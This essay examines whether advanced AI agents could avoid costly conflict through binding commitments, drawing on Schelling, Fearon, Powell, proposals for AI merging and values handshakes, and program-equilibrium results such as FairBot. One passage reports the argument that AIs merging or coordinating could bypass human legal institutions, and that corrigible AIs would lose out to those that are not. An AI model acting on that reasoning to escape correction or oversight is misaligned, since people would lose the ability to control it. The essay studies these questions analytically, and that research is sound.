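# Can advanced AI agents solve coordination problems with binding commitments? The arguments and the historical evidence

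## Coordination problems, wasteful conflict and binding commitments

In a coordination problem, agents choosing separately may reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Two shops cut prices until neither makes a living. Two countries arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. The outcome is a wasteful conflict when it is a fight, a threat or a race, and there was an available settlement that every party would have preferred. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies nearly the same test to AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level), counting a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have suited all the agents involved better.

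People have long dealt with such problems by making binding commitments. A binding commitment is a limit on one's own later choices that one cannot undo, or can undo only by losing more than one gains. For example, a contract enforceable in court lets a buyer and a seller who distrust each other do business, because either would lose more than they gained by breaking it. No court enforces agreements between states or between criminals, so deals that would have benefited all sides fall through.

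Advanced AI agents, software systems that pursue goals over many steps without a person directing each one, might avoid wasteful conflict better than states or criminals do if they could bind themselves in ways that others can check. Some researchers expect such agents to settle nearly every dispute, while others expect that the ability to make commitments will create new conflicts. A third group thinks commitments will hold only where an outside party verifies and enforces them. All of them use tools from game theory and the study of war, most of which predate AI agents by decades.

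### Three games

Most of what follows uses three two-player games. In each, the players choose at the same time, and higher numbers are better. "Cooperating" means staying silent in the first game, hunting the stag in the second and swerving in the third.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | cooperator 0, defector 3 | 1 each |
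| Stag hunt | 3 each | stag hunter 0, hare hunter 2 | 2 each |
| Chicken | 2 each | swerver 1, other driver 3 | 0 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. An ordinary promise to cooperate doesn't help, because a player can make it and then defect. A binding promise can solve the game, but not if one player commits to cooperate unconditionally, because the other will then defect and get 3. Schelling (1980) analyses a game with the same structure in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If the players choose simultaneously, both must make binding promises. If they move in turn, only the second mover needs to be able to make one, and it must depend on what the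 first mover does.

That dependence makes it a conditional commitment: a commitment to act in a certain way if, and only if, the other party does something or has bound itself to do it. (Two computer programs that can read each other could carry the condition in their own code, which is the idea behind program equilibrium.)

The stag hunt looks similar, but neither player wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other hunts it too, because a share of the stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 2. The only worry is whether the partner will turn up, and with these payoffs the stag is the better bet if a hunter thinks the chance of that is above two-thirds. A shared expectation is therefore enough for them to cooperate. Schelling points out that such an agreement enforces itself, since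 once the parties have reached it, nobody has a reason to do anything except what the others expect. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it farfetched that two states would miss the good outcome if coordination were their only problem. That seems right for hunters who can talk to each other, though it may be slightly too strong for those who cannot.

Chicken falls in between. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each would like the other to swerve. To avoid a crash, they need only a shared expectation about who gives way, which a traffic rule or coin toss could provide. Once both expect the same driver to swerve, neither gains by doing anything else. But they disagree about who should swerve, because the driver who swerves gets 1 and the one who keeps going gets 3. A driver who thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve does best to keep going, and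 if both think this, they crash even though neither has reasoned badly. If both made binding promises to swerve, each would get 2. A driver who makes a binding commitment to keep going, first and in plain view, gets 3, but if both drivers make that commitment, they crash.

Binding commitments let both players avoid mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are hardly necessary in the stag hunt, and in chicken one player can use them to force the other to back down.

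### Promises, threats and what makes them bind

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes how a bargainer can gain by giving up options, a paradox he summarizes as "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But the buyer can first make an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason to refuse any price above $16,000, so the seller can accept that amount or lose the sale.

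The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller can also offer the third person a modest sum to call off the bet, which restarts the bargaining with three people.

The first weakness concerns credibility. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe that its maker will keep it, but it need not be binding. A bluffer may be credible without having given up anything, and a party that has bound itself may still fail to convince anyone. To make a commitment both binding and credible, people have to do something visible. In one of Schelling's examples, union leaders rouse their members to expect a wage of $2 so that management can see the leaders would lose control, or their jobs, if they accepted less.

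The second weakness is that the penalty for breaking a commitment may be too small. In the strictest form of commitment, the penalty is so large that the person who made it would always rather comply, but Schelling notes that a modest penalty can be enough if it exceeds the temptation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any unavoidable fine above 1 therefore makes a promise to cooperate binding, while a fine of 0.9 still leaves the player 0.1 better off defecting.

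A commitment can be a promise or a threat. A promise is a commitment that the other party welcomes and can hold its maker to, or release its maker from. Parties need one whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. This right helps a corporation borrow money, because nobody lends to a borrower who cannot get into trouble for not repaying. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve faces a similar problem when he wants to free his victim but fears the victim will inform on him. The victim would gladly promise not to, and both would be better off, but the victim has no way to make the promise binding.

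A threat is a commitment to do something harmful that its maker would rather not do when the time comes, in order to deter the other party. Someone who would want to fight back anyway is only reporting their own incentives when they tell a neighbour that they will fight back if attacked. A promise has to be carried out when it works, but a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, and both sides then face an act that neither wants. Threats and promises are often used together. For example, a government that wants spies to give themselves up has to threaten relentless pursuit and also promise immunity to those who come forward, since without the promise a spy who confesses is no better off than one who hides. Schelling treats threat and promise as two aspects of one tactic, selective and conditional self-commitment.

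A promise is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach and someone can punish it. Schelling had in mind the disarmament talks of the 1950s, where both abilities were in doubt even for governments that might have wanted a treaty. Monitoring is observing what a party does after an agreement is made. Verification is establishing that a party has bound itself as it claims, or that it has complied. Enforcement is ensuring that a party loses more from a breach than it gains. A party can have any of these without the others. For example, people may see a neighbour break a rule that nobody will enforce.

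### Why wars happen although they are costly

Scholars have studied war more closely than any other wasteful conflict, and most of the later work starts from Fearon's analysis. Fearon begins with the obvious fact that fighting destroys lives and resources.

Suppose that sides A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the losses from fighting, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it is never empty as long as fighting causes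 some loss.

For any war, Fearon asks what prevented a deal, and several familiar explanations don't answer that question. One is that no world government stops states from attacking. Another is that the attacker expects to gain, as A does in this example if it now holds only 40. Both are true, but neither explains why B does not offer A 55 and why A does not take it.

The result assumes that the sides do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, that the prize can be divided, and that fighting hurts those who decide on it. The last assumption may fail when leaders send others to die. Fearon sets such cases aside, along with irrational leaders, but grants that they matter. Clifton worries that AI agents could have preferences such as spite. A spiteful agent takes pleasure in the other side's losses, which offsets its own and so shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Agents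 that see no downside to conflict seem unlikely to Clifton, but milder forms of these preferences could make every other cause of conflict worse.

Three explanations pass Fearon's test. The first is private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength, aims or willingness to fight and the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B knows something A does not and puts its own chance at 0.7. Then A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60, which adds up to more than the 100 available. War can also happen when both sides agree that A's chance is 0.6, if A is unsure how much B minds fighting. Suppose B's cost of fighting is 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If A demands 70, B gives way in either case. If A demands 90, B gives way only if its cost is high, and A can expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. Since 74 is more than 70, a rational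 A demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

A cannot find out whether B dreads war by asking, because B would give the same answer either way. Private information leads to war only when there is also a motive to misrepresent it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government, which had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," discounted the warning. Japan had a different problem in 1904. Its chief of staff put the odds of beating Russia at about even, while the Russians thought their own victory almost certain. Japan could have corrected them only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

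The second explanation is a commitment problem, which can arise even between sides that know everything about each other. A deal that would benefit everyone fails because at least one party will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to comply. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings usually deter cheating because the victim can punish it later, but here the victim would be dead. The same problem appears if the prize is 100 and war costs each side 10, as before, but A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will then accept no less than 65 to keep the peace, while B will leave A no more than 55, so no deal satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this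 large often cause wars by themselves. More plausibly, they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

The third explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. For example, only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts its importance, since rivals can pay each other off, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Suppose A would win an indivisible prize worth 100 with probability 0.6. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while fighting, after its costs, is worth 50 and 30, so both would do better with the lottery. The problem is that the rivals have no assurance that the loser would accept the result. This argument seems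 decisive to me, and it leaves two basic causes.

Clifton applies both to AI agents and adds miscoordination, a case like the game of chicken in which each side commits itself while unsure what the other has committed to. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, raises a more general doubt.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions on the list are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present and that only further facts, such as how fast power is shifting, can distinguish the crises that end in war from those that do not.

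### When power shifts

The commitment problem is also most severe when power is shifting. The following example applies Powell's reasoning to small numbers. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.1 in the second period. War reduces each side's payoff by 10, and a war now determines the division in both periods.

Fighting immediately is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period, B could fight and expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so it will concede no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, which is less than the 150 it expects from fighting, so A attacks.

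Yet both sides would do better than in a war if A got between 150 and 170 of the total. B could offer A 100 now and 60 later, which would leave B with 40, compared with 30 from war. B would make this offer sincerely, but in the second period it can get 80 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 40. Both sides can work this out in advance.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the rise in what the growing side can secure by fighting exceeds the surplus that peace would save. Here, what B can secure by fighting rises by 50, from 30 to 80, while the surplus is only 200 − 150 − 30 = 20. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could get just 40 by fighting in the second period and would concede up to 60. Peace could then bring A up to 160, so A would have no need to fight. The break-even point is a fall to 0.4.

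Neither side in this example is hiding anything, and A need not fear that B will ever attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Better information or better intentions would not prevent the fighting.

Powell finds the same mechanism in the gunslingers' problem, where holding fire gives the other side the advantage of shooting first, and in disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them. On Fearon's reading, Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have helped cause a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

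A rising side that cannot bind its future conduct can sometimes limit its future strength instead. If B could give up enough of its coming advantage to keep A's chance of winning above 0.4, A would have no reason to attack, and B would do better than the 30 it would get from war. Under the old European custom of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. Fearon interprets this custom as a way for states to limit their future advantage.

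## The case that advanced agents would settle instead of fighting

Fearon traced rational war to secrets that the parties have reason to keep and promises that nobody can enforce. Those who expect advanced AI agents to settle their disputes think such agents could deal with both. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fighting wastes resources, so some division of the stakes would suit every party better than a fight.
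2. Very capable agents can predict how a fight would end.
3. They can divide the stakes according to that prediction.
4. They can bind themselves to the division by means that people lack.

The first premise is Fearon's, and the exceptions that he and Clifton allowed, such as spite, also apply to AI agents. The essayist Scott Alexander combines the first three premises in *The Hour I First Believed*. *Values handshakes*, on the web forum LessWrong, which has hosted much of this debate, quotes it at length. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an early version of the fourth premise.

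### Merging instead of trading

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, because managers and staff pursue their own interests and somebody has to watch them.

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) argued that two AIs face the same choice between trading and merging but have much more reason to merge. They could build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each AI prefers them, and then give it all their information and assets. Unlike a new manager, who brings private ambitions to the job, the third AI would have only the aims its builders gave it, so they would need to check it only once, during construction.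 Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

If that is right, AIs might keep merging voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could get the same benefit by adopting a common utility function. Each would need assurance that the others had done it, perhaps from a trusted third party. Dai pointed out that this process might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. He also acknowledged that the argument seems to treat a mind as nothing more than a machine for maximizing something, a view he had criticized.

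Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) and drew two consequences. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Humans would mainly need the robots to obey laws that protect property, and he hoped the robots would use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so trying to preserve human legal institutions for this reason would probably be futile.

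The second consequence is that corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them, could be at a disadvantage if the ability to merge helps AIs compete. A corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, because the successor could not satisfy both designs. Both consequences depend on AIs being able to coordinate easily, which Dai called likely but did not claim to have proved.

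### How two AIs would merge

Proponents have sketched a procedure in which two AIs bargain over what a shared successor will pursue, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down.

The gradual transfer strongly discourages cheating. Suppose each AI holds 100 units of resources and hands over one unit at a time, continuing only if the other does the same. An AI that stops partway ends up at most one unit ahead of the other and loses whatever it would have gained from completing the merger. This deterrent weakens near the end, when little remains to be gained. But by then the successor holds nearly all the resources, and it can enforce the rest of the deal if the two AIs designed it to collect whatever either of them withholds.

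Each of the original AIs would prefer that the other shut down first, but one that has handed over everything gains little by continuing to run. The greater risk is that one of them has secretly kept some resources or a copy of itself, which the other could not discover by watching the construction site.

### What the successor would want

In Alexander's story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has several reasons not to fight. It might lose and be wiped out. It would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. Even winning might leave it too weak to resist a third party, and the losing superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might do terrible damage before it was destroyed. Fighting is also unnecessary if both can work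 out who would win.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes thumbtacks agree that the paperclip AI would win a fight with probability 60 percent. Each then replaces its program with that of an agreed successor, which turns the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. LessWrong calls this a values handshake.

Alexander thinks merging beats a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. A merged AI can present a united front to outsiders, and it can put every resource to its best use without trading. Suppose one region can yield 100 paperclips or 50 thumbtacks, and another can yield 50 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of each region and they don't trade, they make 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks, while a merged AI can make 100 of each.

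A "60–40 mix" is hard to write into a utility function. Dai's weighted average would be *w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × thumbtacks. With *w* = 0.6, the first region is worth 60 as paperclips and 20 as thumbtacks, while the second is worth 30 as paperclips and 40 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes 100 of each. Raising *w* slightly to 0.7 makes the second region worth 35 as paperclips and 30 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks, leaving the thumbtack AI with nothing. If both regions suited both products equally well, any weight above one-half, including 0.6, would lead the successor to make only paperclips.

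The two AIs could avoid this by drawing lots, with a 60 percent chance that the successor makes only paperclips. Each side would have the same odds as in a war, without the damage. They would not need the lottery if each AI valued additional units less the more it had. For example, if every doubling of output is worth the same to each AI, a successor that gives their goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would divide a common stock of material exactly 60–40.

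The two AIs must also agree on units for their utilities. Multiplying all of one AI's utilities by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged, but gives them far more weight when its utilities are averaged with the other AI's.

Different beliefs also complicate a merger. Dai suggested averaging the two AIs' probabilities along with their utilities. But suppose one AI thinks an event is 80 percent likely and the other thinks it is 20 percent likely. Both would prefer a successor that serves the first AI if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, because each would then expect an 80 percent chance of getting its way. Such a merger includes a bet, and the AI with the worse forecasts will tend to lose influence over the successor.

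### Is it enough to know who would win?

Alexander's two AIs know the odds and agree on them. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, one commenter argued that wars happen only when the parties lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they would agree to skip the costs of fighting. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

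A reply in the same discussion gave a counterexample. Countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could each save $1 trillion by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing binds A to the result, A will attack anyway after losing the roll, which raises its chance of taking over B to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation for the one-in-ten chance it gives up. But once A rules B, it can take the compensation back.

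Whether A would attack after losing the roll depends on how much it values ruling B. A gains from war if 0.9 times that value exceeds $1 trillion, so any value above about $1.1 trillion is enough. B would also fight after losing if it valued its independence at more than $10 trillion, because a one-in-ten chance of keeping it would then justify the cost of war. If the loser would fight anyway, the roll does not prevent war. Powell found the same problem in lotteries over indivisible prizes, and better forecasting does not solve it. The second and third premises therefore give little reason to expect a settlement without the fourth.

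Agents also need a way to reach common knowledge, since each has reason to exaggerate its strength. Binding promises can help. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a prize of 100. It did not know whether fighting would cost B 30 (probability 0.6) or 10 (probability 0.4), so it demanded 90 and risked war.

Now suppose B can prove its cost, and A binds itself in advance to demand only 69 if B proves that the cost is low. A low-cost B gets 31 by disclosing and 30 by fighting, so it discloses. A can then demand 90 from a B that doesn't disclose, since only a high-cost B would stay silent. War never happens, and A expects 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 69 = 81.6, up from 74.

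Proving such things may be very difficult, and doing so can give away an advantage, as it would have for Japan in 1904. Proponents suggest that AIs could agree on a checking procedure before revealing anything to it. They could also simulate the war, or fight it in one percent of the disputed space, and accept the result as binding.

However, a rival might dismiss a small trial as a bluff, and inspection might expose weaknesses that have nothing to do with the dispute. If inspecting B let A raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the value of fighting to a low-cost B would fall from 30 to 20. B should then refuse inspection unless A has already bound itself not to exploit what it learns. An agent with a valuable enough secret may prefer to fight rather than reveal it.

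Some proponents answer that sufficiently rational agents would never pass up a mutual gain, so they would find some way around these obstacles. This comes close to making the conclusion true by definition, and it leaves open whether anyone will build systems that are rational in that sense. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma pass up a mutual gain without making a mistake in reasoning.

### Is bargaining the only hard part?

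To settle a conflict, the parties first have to bargain over which outcome to choose among those that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. They then need enforcement to make sure nobody cheats on the agreement. Some optimists hold that AIs would find enforcement easy, because they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor, and that only bargaining would remain hard.

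Among people, enforcement often seems to be a bigger obstacle than bargaining. Everyone in a large company might gain if they all stopped shirking and playing office politics, but nobody can enforce such a deal. Universities can reward researchers for publishing papers, which are easy to count, but find it much harder to reward work on the most important problems. Better bargaining would help little in either case, so AIs that could enforce agreements easily would have a great advantage.

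It is less clear that they could. An AI might show others its code and an exact record of its memory, which no person can do. But people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to act anonymously or hide from a government. A program that can copy itself to any computer may find it easier to break a promise and disappear. An AI could also display one program while running another. Dai's plan avoids this problem by having both parties build the successor from scratch. This works best when the parties hand over everything they have. It helps less with ordinary deals, which leave both free to use their own resources.

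Bargaining would remain difficult even with perfect enforcement. Suppose again that A would win a prize of 100 with probability 0.6, and that fighting would cost A 10 and B 30. Both sides would then prefer a settlement to war if it gave A between 50 and 90. Alexander's rule, which follows the odds of victory, gives A 60. Another reasonable rule splits the savings from peace equally and gives A 70. A will favour the equal split and B will favour the odds, and if neither gives way, they may fight over which rule is fair.

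The equal split also rewards A for making war worse for B. If B's cost of fighting had been 10, A would have received 60. A weapon that raises B's cost from 10 to 30 is therefore worth 10 to A, even if A never uses it. B has the same incentive, so both may arm just to improve their bargaining positions.

Optimists reply that the AIs would foresee this race and settle before it began, on terms that reflected what each could have built. This would require the AIs to meet early enough and agree about each other's potential. They would also need a way to distinguish bargaining from extortion. Even some people who think enforcement is easy consider this the hardest part of the problem.

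### Cheaper deals between ordinary agents

Economists make a more modest case that does not require superintelligence. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. Buyers and sellers have to discover prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side complies. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents acting for people and companies could greatly reduce these costs.

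An agent can negotiate without taking up much of a person's time, so it can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. In January 2026, it might start negotiating a rental for summer 2027. Shahidi and colleagues also describe how commitments could help people exchange sensitive information. A job seeker may want to know about maternity leave but worry that asking will put the employer off. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer learns nothing about the applicant from the question.

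Making deals easier to reach won't necessarily lead to better outcomes. An agent can help a job applicant by writing a tailored application for every vacancy. But when many applicants use agents, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose well. Easier communication then creates a new coordination problem. Agents may also withhold information to get their users better prices, and sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen.

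These agents would also work under existing laws and platform rules. Shahidi and colleagues expect the agents to make commitments cheaper to enforce, but consider it unsettled who should be liable when an agent causes harm. They also warn that one party could pose as many by creating fake identities. Their argument supports the idea that AI agents can find and write deals cheaply much more strongly than the idea that agents could keep the peace where no court or platform has power over them.

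It also weakens Dai's case for merging. He assumed AIs that traded would still face the usual costs of bargaining and enforcement. If those costs fall far enough, agents can get most of the benefits of cooperation without merging.

Other economists attach similar conditions to their forecasts. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that automating search, contracting, monitoring and verification will shift the boundary between firms and markets. It adds that the technology could spread its benefits widely or concentrate them, depending on the institutions in place. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, likewise write that the outcome depends on the institutions people choose to build around the agents.

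### Agents without an explicit utility function

Dai's merger requires averaging two utility functions. But today's leading AI agents run on neural networks that developers train on examples and feedback, and whatever values an agent has may be spread through its network in a form that nobody can easily extract.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) raises this objection and doubts that even near-copies of one mind would cooperate easily. In the discussion, a reader asked what would happen if many uploaded copies of one man thought they should be in charge. The author answered that the copies would not decide anything collectively, and that most would end up working individually for the people who had created them or worked with them most closely.

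Defenders of merging reply that the AIs need not write down their utility functions. If they could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, they could build a successor to maximize a weighted average of the two evaluations. To choose the weights, though, each would probably need to understand the internal workings of the other's network.

An AI's evaluating parts may also be too entangled with the rest to separate. Defenders reply that AIs with separable aims would then merge and outcompete the others. This could happen, but only if designing an AI to have separable aims doesn't make it much less capable, and defenders offer no evidence for this.

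A broader defence, which does not rely on utility functions, is that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and some of those minds should be better at cooperating than humans are. Since cooperation brings benefits, competition should favour them. But in evolution, organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing can spread by exploiting those that cooperate. Cooperation is a reliable advantage only for agents that can make sure it is mutual, so this defence also needs the fourth premise.

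Copying might make some of this unnecessary. A developer can run millions of instances of one model and update them all together, and instances with the same aims have less to bargain over. But copies that work for rival owners may receive conflicting instructions, and copying doesn't help agents from different developers that want different things. Such agents might still make binding commitments without merging if each could read the other's program and make its own behaviour depend on what it found.

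## How mutually readable programs can make cooperation stable

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then outputs an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004, mainly to model economic dealings between programs on the internet. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that it can also describe human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

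A program that its owner can no longer change is a binding commitment, and the other side can check it by reading the program. The commitment can also be conditional, because what the program does may depend on the other side's code.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character and defects otherwise.

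In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two copies of this program get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the remaining copy finds the difference and defects, so the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, so the two copies are in equilibrium. A player would still get more by defecting if the other side's action were fixed, but here a player can't change its action without changing its program, and the other program reacts to that change.

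This program is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. If one player adds a single space to the code, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Two players who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently, and so fail to cooperate even though they wanted the same thing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that all defect against each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

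A program could instead simulate the other one and copy its action. But if both do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld later found a form of mutual simulation that works, and argued that it needs less computation than the main alternative, searching for a proof.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms are enough because programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so a claim about what a program does becomes a claim about arithmetic.

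FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms prove only true statements. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects, since the code of each clearly shows what it will do.

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule, but one might expect defection because each proof seems to need the other first.

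Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the question. If a set of axioms proves that a statement *P* is true if it has a proof from those axioms, then the axioms also prove *P* itself. In symbols, where □*P* means "*P* has such a proof", a proof of □*P* → *P* guarantees a proof of *P*.

This is surprising because "if it has a proof, it is true" seems true of any statement. According to the theorem, the axioms can prove this only about statements that they already prove. For example, because 0 = 1 is false, proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

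Now let *A* be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the statement "the second cooperates with the first". The argument has five steps:

1. The code of the first program shows that if *B* has a proof, *A* is true. The code of the second shows that if *A* has a proof, *B* is true.
2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each part.
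4. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then "*A* and *B*" is true. The axioms can prove this, because every step so far follows from the code and ordinary logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" therefore has a proof. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof follows from the programs' code, so each program can find it separately without waiting for the other's answer.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the circle by using a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, *L*, is "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true." If *L* has a proof, the axioms can also prove that it has one, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together, these two proofs give a proof of *P*. The axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so they prove "if *L* has a proof, then *P* has a proof". By assumption, they also prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true". Combining these gives "if *L* has a proof,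 then *P* is true", which is *L*. So *L* has a proof, and by the earlier reasoning, *P* has one too.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium for much the same reason as two exact copies. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1, because FairBot defects too, and switching to one that cooperates gets at most 2. But small differences in the code no longer prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms.

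### Why a more lenient program does worse

The same argument leads to mutual defection for a program that looks friendlier than FairBot. Critch and colleagues describe one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. With "defects" in place of "cooperates", the five steps show that two such programs find a proof of mutual defection, so each gets 1, where two FairBots would get 2. The outcome depends on which action needs a proof and which is the default.

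The lenient program does even worse against FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled this case, which had been an open problem. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into the lenient program. If both have the same search limit and the axioms treat the two words symmetrically, the programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 3 and the lenient program 0.

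Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, since it gets 2 from them when it could get 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

No program does best against every opponent, because a player can always write an opponent that punishes some arbitrary feature of that program's code. For example, an opponent could cooperate with every program except FairBot.

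### How long the search must be

A real program can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that checks every string of up to *k* characters to see whether it is a valid proof. If *k* is 10, no relevant proof is short enough, so two such programs both defect.

A short proof search leaves the lenient program open to exploitation. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't prove that even a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, roughly 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

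Raising the limit can help two FairBots cooperate because the proof that both searches succeed grows much more slowly than the limit, so above some threshold it fits. The proof can refer to the limit by writing down a number, and one billion takes only ten digits. If the proof had to describe both searches in full, it might always exceed the limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches that guarantees cooperation above such a threshold. The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold.

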